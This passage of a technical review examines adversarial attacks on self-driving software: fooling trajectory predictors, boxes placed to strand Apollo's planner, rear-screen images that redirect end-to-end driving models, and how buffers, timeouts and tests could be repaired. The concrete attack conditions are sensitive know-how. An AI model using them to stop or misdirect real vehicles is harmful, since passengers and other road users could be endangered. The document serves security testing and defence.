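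In one example, the attacker drives straight ahead beside the self-driving car, but the network predicts a lane change. Under the logic of Apollo's planner, the self-driving car would brake at 12 metres per second squared, harder than the software's limit for normal driving. In a simulator, an attack also made Apollo 6.0 brake for a falsely predicted lane change.

This needless braking is a semantic denial of service, but the planner is not at fault because the predicted path crosses the car's lane. PlanFuzz would miss the braking because the conditions of the invariant do not hold.

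The attacker uses an ordinary car but has to drive it with unusual precision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could steer it along the calculated path. The attacker must also estimate where other road users will be, but this is a smaller obstacle. When the researchers replaced the true future positions with predictions, the attack kept 95 per cent of its effect on the model they tested.

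### Paths that a real car could follow

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) objected in *AdvDO* that some of these paths were physically unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues limited forward acceleration for Apolloscape to 9.9 metres per second squared, about the maximum Cao and colleagues give for a top sports car.

Cao and colleagues reran the attack on nuScenes, another city-driving dataset, and found that 9 to 14 per cent of the paths broke the limits of vehicle dynamics. After they corrected the limits, the attack raised the average error by at most about 3 per cent.

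This is a serious objection, but the rerun was weaker than the original test even before the correction. The average error of Trajectron++, a model that uses a map, rose by 35 per cent in the rerun, compared with 153 per cent in the original. The rerun used 30 search steps instead of up to 100, which may explain part of the difference. The original percentages are probably too high for a real car, but perhaps by less than the rerun implies.

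Cao and colleagues' method, AdvDO, searches over acceleration and steering instead of changing positions directly. It raised the average error by 70 to 85 per cent without breaking the limits. They then connected the predictions to two planners that updated their plans every half second. The car hit another vehicle in 12 of 150 scenes when it used a rule-based planner, and in 7 when it used a planner that optimizes its path. The optimizing planner also left the road in 23 scenes, while the rule-based one never did because it keeps to the middle of the lane. This attacker knows the future path of every road user, so the results are better evidence of how badly the system can fail than of what a driver could achieve.

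Schumann and colleagues point out another way to overestimate an attack. An attacker who intends to turn left may change their approach so that the network predicts they will go straight. If the changed approach makes the left turn impossible, the attacker's car will go straight and the prediction was right. Most earlier methods changed only the past path and measured the error against the original future, so they could count this correct prediction as an error. Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking that the changed path joined the original smoothly. Schumann and colleagues also adjust and constrain the future path, so that the attacker can still make the intended manoeuvre.

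### A display on the car ahead

*Beyond Crash* extends the threat to end-to-end driving models. Its tool, JackZebra, controls a car with a screen on its rear that drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. The screen shows images that influence the victim's steering. JackZebra changes the images based on how the victim responds, to try to lead it to a destination the attacker chooses.

In the stronger version of the threat model, the attacker has the weights of the victim's driving model or of a similar one. In the weaker version, the attacker has no access to the victim's model and prepares the images using a different one. Neither attacker can see the model's live outputs or the planned route.

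The researchers tested JackZebra on two driving models in a simulator. For each of 13 routes, they created three false routes, on which the victim had to go the wrong way at one, two and three junctions respectively. An attack succeeded if the victim came within 6 metres of the false destination within ten minutes. With access to the models' weights, JackZebra redirected each model on 34 of the 39 false routes. Across both models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts with one wrong junction and 20 of 26 with three.

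Some failures came from simulator crashes or from traffic that separated the cars, so the images may work slightly more often than these figures suggest. A repeat of the test should also include runs with the lead car's screen off, because a learned model might tend to follow the vehicle ahead anyway. Both attacked systems rely mainly on a front camera, so the results provide little evidence about a Waymo car, which also uses LiDAR, radar and a detailed map.

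The test without access to the weights was much smaller. The researchers prepared images on one version of a driving model called TCP and used them against two related versions on four routes. One version followed all four false routes to the end. The other completed two and covered 89 and 79 per cent of the remaining two. The paper's text gives 100 per cent throughout, which doesn't match these detailed results.

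On average, the second version covered 92 per cent of the false routes, almost the same as the 92.9 per cent for TCP with access. But the comparison uses only four routes, and all three versions use the same type of network to process images. The result supports the claim that an attack could still work after a software update, but it is only weak evidence that the attack would work on another company's car.

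The physical test used model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The victim car was always instructed to go straight, but in one of two settings, an image meant to turn it left made it steer about 20 degrees left on average. The images therefore work through a real camera at small scale, but this work does not show the same effect on a full-sized car.

Redirection keeps a passenger from reaching their destination, as does the Apollo fault in which a close follower makes the car miss its turn. But the car attacked in JackZebra keeps driving and isn't overly cautious, so a threat model should list redirection as a separate attacker goal from semantic denial of service.

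### How much inside knowledge helps

Zhang and colleagues compared white-box and black-box attacks on Apolloscape. Their black-box attacker can't see the weights but can submit paths to the model and read its predictions. They compared the attacks on six error measures and describe their performance as "very similar". The white-box attack needed smaller changes to the path, so access to the weights mainly made the attack subtler.

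Their explanation is that the attacker has few choices. A path in this dataset consists of six past positions, or only 12 numbers, and physical limits restrict each one. Trial and error can search that space well. An image on a screen contains far more numbers, so the result may not extend to attacks like JackZebra.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a search can succeed with even less feedback. The attacker learns only whether each path shifted the prediction far enough, not by how much. Within 1,000 attempts per scene, the attack made vehicles appear to be starting a different manoeuvre in 76 to 81 per cent of cases for models without a map, and 41 per cent for one with a map.

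Producing those yes-or-no answers requires comparing the model's prediction with the vehicle's real path. So, as with TrashFuzz, the black-box attacker in both papers needs a working copy to practise on, or has to hope that an attack prepared on one model will transfer to another. The table compares the evidence.

| Source | With the weights | With a copy to query | With only a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
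| Zhang and colleagues, on Apolloscape | Average error up 239% | "Very similar" | About 16 to 65% of the error on the original model |
| Cao and colleagues | Average error up 70 to 85% | Not tested | Transfer rate of at least 77% between models with the same core network |
| Li and colleagues | Not tested | 41 to 81% success | Not tested |
| *Beyond Crash* | 34 of 39 routes | Not tested | 79 to 100% of each of four routes, on related models |

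How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the target model. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of transferred paths increased the prediction error at least somewhat. Paths prepared on other models caused over 60 per cent of the original error on the simplest model, but only about 16 per cent on Trajectron++, which uses more information about each vehicle.

Seyam and colleagues provide indirect evidence that planners also differ in their weaknesses. Training DiffusionDrive on scenes designed to defeat it cut its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for scenes designed to defeat SparseDrive. The choice of training scenes made less difference for SparseDrive.

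A threat model for a learned model should therefore specify whether the attacker has the weights, a working copy, or only a related model. "Black-box" could mean either of the last two, and the difference between them may matter more than whether the attacker can read the weights.

### Whether a crafted display is an ordinary object

JackZebra's screen is arguably an ordinary object because vehicles already carry rear displays for advertising, and other drivers might take the lead car for a van with a bright advertisement. The lead car also stays outside the victim vehicle and generally obeys traffic rules.

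But the JackZebra attack depends on what the screen shows, and the attacker must prepare the images on the victim's model or a related one. A cardboard box beside the Apollo lane works whatever is printed on it, and any box of the same size can replace it.

The rule that the car must identify and locate each object correctly excludes mirrors. This rule may be impossible to check on a single end-to-end network, which need not produce a list of objects. A practical alternative is to replace the prepared image with ordinary advertisements of the same size and brightness. If the car still takes the wrong turn, an ordinary display is enough to cause the failure. If only the prepared image causes the wrong turn, testers should report it as a crafted appearance.

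Crafted appearances can also cause needless braking. *Off the Rails* (2026) assumes an attacker who has full access to a learned planner's weights and can place a pattern on a physical surface that the car sees. One of the attack's goals is abrupt deceleration. Developers of end-to-end cars have good reason to test for this, since they may have to retrain the same network whether a box or a pattern causes the stop. But the attacker needs very different skills in the two cases.

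An attacker following a calculated path drives an ordinary car, but the exact sequence of small speed changes may be unusual. A tester can add a normal driver's steering and timing errors to the path and check whether the prediction is still wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that a small fraction of normal paths show the same uneven acceleration, so some drivers might cause the failure by accident.

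The attacks in this section use moving cars, screens or patterns, so they don't show whether two plain boxes beside a narrow lane would permanently stop a learned planner. A tester could find out by placing the boxes in simulated sensor data, using the planned speed to guide the search, and applying the same planning invariant as for Apollo. The tester would need a working copy of the driving system, but not access to its weights.

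## Choosing repairs and reporting what the tests show

Of the nine faults that PlanFuzz found, only the visibility check in Apollo (V4) looks like an ordinary coding mistake. The other eight come from margins and rules that also keep the car away from people and other vehicles. Wan and colleagues expect these to be harder to repair, because the car's safety may already depend on the existing settings.

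### Correcting a mistake in the code

The repair for V4 is a short change that clears what the code recorded about one obstacle before it starts on the next. The car would still refuse to borrow the oncoming lane when a single large obstacle hides the view. The developer should also test a row of small obstacles, because the corrected code would judge each one separately even if together they hid an oncoming car.

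Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes of failure they found in Apollo 7.0. All four involved wrong settings, in some cases combined with another error. The failures disappeared, and later tests showed no apparent side effects. Kim and colleagues consider errors in path optimization riskier to repair, because a change there could make Apollo fail in situations it already handles.

Developers often make small repairs. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,331 fixes from Apollo and Autoware and found that path planning and configuration were among the most common types. They counted only fixes that changed a single file, so the collection probably under-represents repairs that redesign a whole rule.

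### Making a buffer smaller

For Apollo's blocked lane, a short calculation gives the cost of a smaller buffer. Let b be the buffer on each side, in metres. Two boxes at the edges of a 2.7-metre lane leave a free width of 2.7 − 2b, and the car drives on if it fits:

2.7 − 2b ≥ 2.11
b ≤ 0.295

The developer would have to cut the buffer from 0.4 metres to just under 0.3, which removes about a quarter of the clearance on each side. Even the smaller buffer leaves no margin for perception error. If perception places each box 5 centimetres too far towards the lane, the buffer can be at most 0.245 metres.

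The smaller buffer would apply to every static obstacle, including those inside a lane. Apollo currently needs a gap of 2.91 metres between two obstacles, but with a buffer of 0.295 metres it would enter a gap of 2.7 metres. It could also pass 10 centimetres closer to a parked van whose door might open. Autoware's buffer would have to shrink much more, from 1.2 metres to less than 0.375 metres for a car 1.95 metres wide.

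For the fault in which a follower prevents a lane change, lowering the threshold makes the attack harder but may not stop it. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the developer lowers the threshold from 2.5 to 2.2 metres. Apollo would then ignore a follower 2.11 metres wide in the middle of its own lane, but still react to one within 45 centimetres of the line. An attacker could trigger the fault by driving about 25 centimetres off centre, which would hardly look odd. A threshold at the line itself, 1.75 metres, would stop this attack, but Apollo would not notice a vehicle moving over until it began to cross the line.

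Thresholds around pedestrians are the hardest to reduce. Somebody standing a metre from the road can walk into it in about 0.7 seconds, while a car at 30 kilometres per hour covers about 6 metres. A shorter threshold would help the car get past a person who is reading a phone, but it would leave less room to brake for one who steps out.

### Changing the margin with speed or situation

Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that depends on speed, since a slower car needs less room. They leave the design to future work, but a made-up rule shows how it could operate. With v as the speed in metres per second:

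b = 0.2 + 0.02v

At 36 kilometres per hour this gives the present buffer of 0.4 metres. The car can pass the boxes in the 2.7-metre lane only if the buffer is at most 0.295 metres, so it would have to slow to 4.75 metres per second, or about 17 kilometres per hour. The attacker could therefore still slow the car but could no longer strand it. At 50 kilometres per hour the buffer would be about 0.48 metres, which is more cautious than the present one.

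The planner would have to apply this rule to the speed at which the car could pass, instead of the car's current speed. Otherwise it might brake for a lane that looks blocked, find the lane open once the car has slowed, speed up, and brake again.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) extends the idea with a planner that learns during the drive how unpredictably a nearby human driver behaves and adjusts its safety margins to match. This could reduce needless caution around ordinary drivers, but an attacker might be able to widen the margins by driving erratically.

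Developers can also change the planner's settings for particular situations. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules that do this for Apollo 9.0. The model receives pictures of the moment when the car broke a requirement and of a near miss shortly before. It then writes a rule that, for example, increases the following distance when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead.

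In one test of FixDrive, Apollo got stuck behind a stationary vehicle. Only 15 per cent of the suggested repairs worked, but the car always completed the trip with a working repair. Each suggestion cost less than 8 cents, so a working one would cost about 50 cents on average, plus the cost of the simulations needed to identify it. FixDrive used GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models may need fewer attempts.

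The FixDrive results also show that more caution in one setting can prevent a needless stop. In some scenarios, Apollo had driven too close to a stationary vehicle to get around it, and a larger following distance fixed this. To check for side effects, Sun and colleagues applied their repairs to 269 of Apollo's official scenarios. Completed trips rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from nine to eight. However, the rules can change only the planner's settings, so they may have no effect if Apollo's logic still prevents it from overtaking.

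A separate module can instead correct decisions while the car is driving. In *ADReFT*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a module to recognise dangerous situations and choose how strongly to change the throttle or brakes. They tested it in simulation with perfect object data, on a learned driving system called Roach and a modular one called Pylot.

| | Collisions prevented, Roach | Good runs spoiled, Roach | Collisions prevented, Pylot | Good runs spoiled, Pylot |
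|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReFT | 90.5% | 5.5% | 78.5% | 2.5% |
| Emergency braking in unusual situations | 56.5% | 7.5% | 34.5% | 4.5% |

Emergency braking prevented fewer collisions and spoiled more good runs, so the most cautious response was not the safest. Both figures are worth reporting for any repair. Cheng and colleagues were trying to prevent collisions, but a team repairing needless stops would also have to count the runs in which the car stayed put for no good reason.

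### Timeouts, suspicious layouts and remote help

A timeout can turn a permanent stop into a delay. Apollo's existing timeout at stop signs fails when two parked bicycles remain on its waiting list. The developer could instead remove from the list any vehicle or bicycle that has not moved for ten seconds while the junction was clear. A hesitant driver might set off just as the timeout ends, so the car should creep forward and be ready to stop again.

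An attacker could still delay each car by ten seconds, but a smaller distance threshold could remove that delay too. Apollo looks for a lane within 5 metres of the bicycle, but a bicycle inside a lane 3.6 metres wide is never more than 1.8 metres from the centre.

Timeouts suit stops where the car is waiting for someone to move. They would be dangerous in the width check, because waiting does not widen a gap. If two boxes really left too little room, a car that drove on after a minute would hit them.

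Wan and colleagues also suggest detecting the attack, for instance by recognising how objects have been arranged beside the road. However, two bins left out on collection day can form the same pattern as two boxes an attacker has placed on opposite sides of a narrow lane. The car also needs a safe response. If it stops, the attacker has succeeded. If it drives through with a smaller buffer, that buffer must also be safe for bins, so the developer could use it without the detector. Detection would be more useful to the operator, who could send other cars along a different street.

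Remote assistance requires no change to the planner's rules, and a person can often see at once that a lane is open. But the boxes will stop the next car too. If 20 robotaxis pass them in an hour and each call takes three minutes, one attacker keeps one employee busy full-time. The employee also needs a way to override the buffer, or the planner may stop again as soon as it takes back control. Remote assistance did not solve the Waymo car's problem at the traffic cones, and it could not keep up with requests during the San Francisco power cut.

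### Caution and progress in learned planners

A learned planner has no 0.4-metre setting to reduce, so developers have to balance caution against progress mainly through training. The order of training may matter. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) presents scenes in which a planner that learned safety first avoided collisions but stopped short, while another, whose training favoured progress, drove further and collided. The paper's own method trains the planner for progress first and then safety, and that planner travelled further without colliding. Because the scenes were selected, they are weak evidence of how often each failure occurs.

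Other recent planners still trade progress for safety. *ConsistencyPlanner* (2026) reports fewer collisions and less driving off the road, but its planner sometimes made less progress than the baseline, mainly because it held back at junctions. The planner in *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) reduced the collision rate by over 20 per cent. It often slows down or gives way at junctions and then speeds up again, which the paper presents as an acceptable trade-off.

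An average progress score is reasonable for measuring short delays, but it can hide a permanent stop. A planner that loses two seconds at every junction could score the same as one that occasionally stops and never restarts. An attack test should therefore count permanent stops separately.

*Vision and Language* (2026) discusses planners that follow instructions in words. If such a planner gives too much weight to "stop" or "wait", it may brake needlessly, risk a rear-end collision or cause deadlock at a junction. The paper suggests treating these instructions as soft constraints and checking them again as the scene changes.

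### What a test result proves

When PlanFuzz finds a fault, anyone with the same software can load the example and confirm that this version of the planner makes the wrong decision for that input. A search that finds no faults doesn't prove that the planner has none.

In Apollo's 2.7-metre lane, two boxes cause the fault if their distances from the lines add up to less than 0.21 metres. Suppose a tester puts one box on each side, level with each other, at random distances of up to 10 metres from the lines. The share of placements that cause the fault is:

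(0.21² / 2) / 10² ≈ 0.00022

That is about 1 in 4,500, so a thousand random tests would miss the fault about 80 per cent of the time. The tester could truthfully report a thousand passes, and an attacker who knew about the buffer could still stop the car on the first attempt. A guided search would do better only if the recorded drives include a lane this narrow.

Code coverage gives a partial idea of what the tests missed. Kim and colleagues' figure of 63 per cent decision coverage does not describe the whole planner, because it excludes unreachable code, code that runs only after a configuration change, and situations outside the scope of their tests. A test can also reach a decision without trying every value that affects it. For example, two boxes half a metre from the lane can exercise Apollo's width check without revealing the fault.

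Carmakers have no settled answer to this problem. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established automotive company. Five of them rated 12 open questions about testing. The question of how to argue that tests of an end-to-end system are complete tied for the highest score, 4.4 out of 5. In the literature, Song and colleagues found 16 relevant studies on ways to test such systems but only one on completeness.

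A developer who checks a repair only against PlanFuzz's examples may wrongly conclude that it works. Suppose the example has each box 10 centimetres outside its line, and the developer reduces Apollo's buffer to 0.35 metres. The free width in the example becomes 2.2 metres, so the car drives on. But boxes right against the lines still leave only 2.0 metres, and the car stops. The developer should search again after the repair, and the report should give the range of positions the tester checked.

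### Estimating how hard an attacker must search

*Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) proposes reporting how difficult it is to defeat a particular protection. The team's tool, PARAPET, comes from MITRE, an American research organisation.

The tester first writes a probabilistic model of what the attacker can do, how the protection works, and how to tell whether the car is behaving properly. PARAPET then searches for a disturbance, meaning a set of attacker choices, that will probably make the car break a stated safety rule. It runs each attempt in a simulator and scores it by the estimated probability that the car breaks the rule, because the same disturbance may not succeed every time. It chooses new attempts by Bayesian optimization, which D4+ also uses. If the search fails, PARAPET returns the attempts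 and an estimate of how many an attacker with a similar strategy would need.

The researchers demonstrated PARAPET on one use case, a stop sign with a printed pattern that can make an object detector miss it. The attacker could vary the strength of the pattern and the sign's height and three angles. The protection used sensor fusion to compare the results of two object detectors with the car's satellite position and a map of stop signs. If it detected a possible attack, it alerted the driver and switched off autonomous driving. PARAPET ran 150 search steps of about an hour each and found no disturbance that defeated the protection.

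This is useful evidence about one search method, but another method might succeed sooner. Molina-Markham and colleagues left it to future work to measure how much of the search space they had covered. They also tried three disturbances with a real car, and the scores ranked them in the same order as in simulation. Three disturbances would match that order by chance one time in six, so the result only weakly supports the simulator.

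A dummy protection that never raised an alert scored about the same as the real one on some disturbances, so a fixed test set made up of those would have ranked the two as equal. The same could happen with Apollo's buffer. A test with both boxes 10 centimetres outside the lines would rate buffers of 0.35 and 0.29 metres as equally good, although boxes against the lines defeat only the 0.35-metre buffer. Testers should therefore search for weaknesses in each protection separately.

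PARAPET's use case is an attack on perception, and its scoring would need to change to evaluate attacks that cause needless stops. PARAPET scores an unnecessary alert as only a mild success for the attacker. In a driverless robotaxi, the same alert might stop the car, which is the goal of a semantic denial-of-service attack. A team could adapt the method by using a planning invariant as the safety rule and giving a permanent stop the highest score.

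### What a report should state

The claim "Two boxes can stop Apollo" is true of the planner that Wan and colleagues tested, but it omits the lane width and the level of testing. The table lists what a sound report should include, with that fault as the example.

| Item | Entry for Apollo's blocked lane |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A permanent stop on an open road |
| Knowledge | White-box for the planner; the tester also had recorded inputs and saved internal variables |
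| Permitted objects | Static objects, 0.5 to 2 m in each dimension, outside the lane |
| Invariant | On a single-lane road, the car keeps driving if all static objects are outside the lane; no minimum clearance |
| Software version | Apollo 3.0 and 5.0, with the fault also confirmed in 6.0; in 5.0, a 0.4 m buffer and a 2.11 m car |
| Roads covered | Five single-lane drives: three straight, with lanes 2.7, 3.0 and 3.5 m wide, and two curved |
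| Level of testing | Planner only, one decision at a time; no end-to-end or real-vehicle test of this fault |
| Sensor data | Assumed correct, with the true size and position of every added object |
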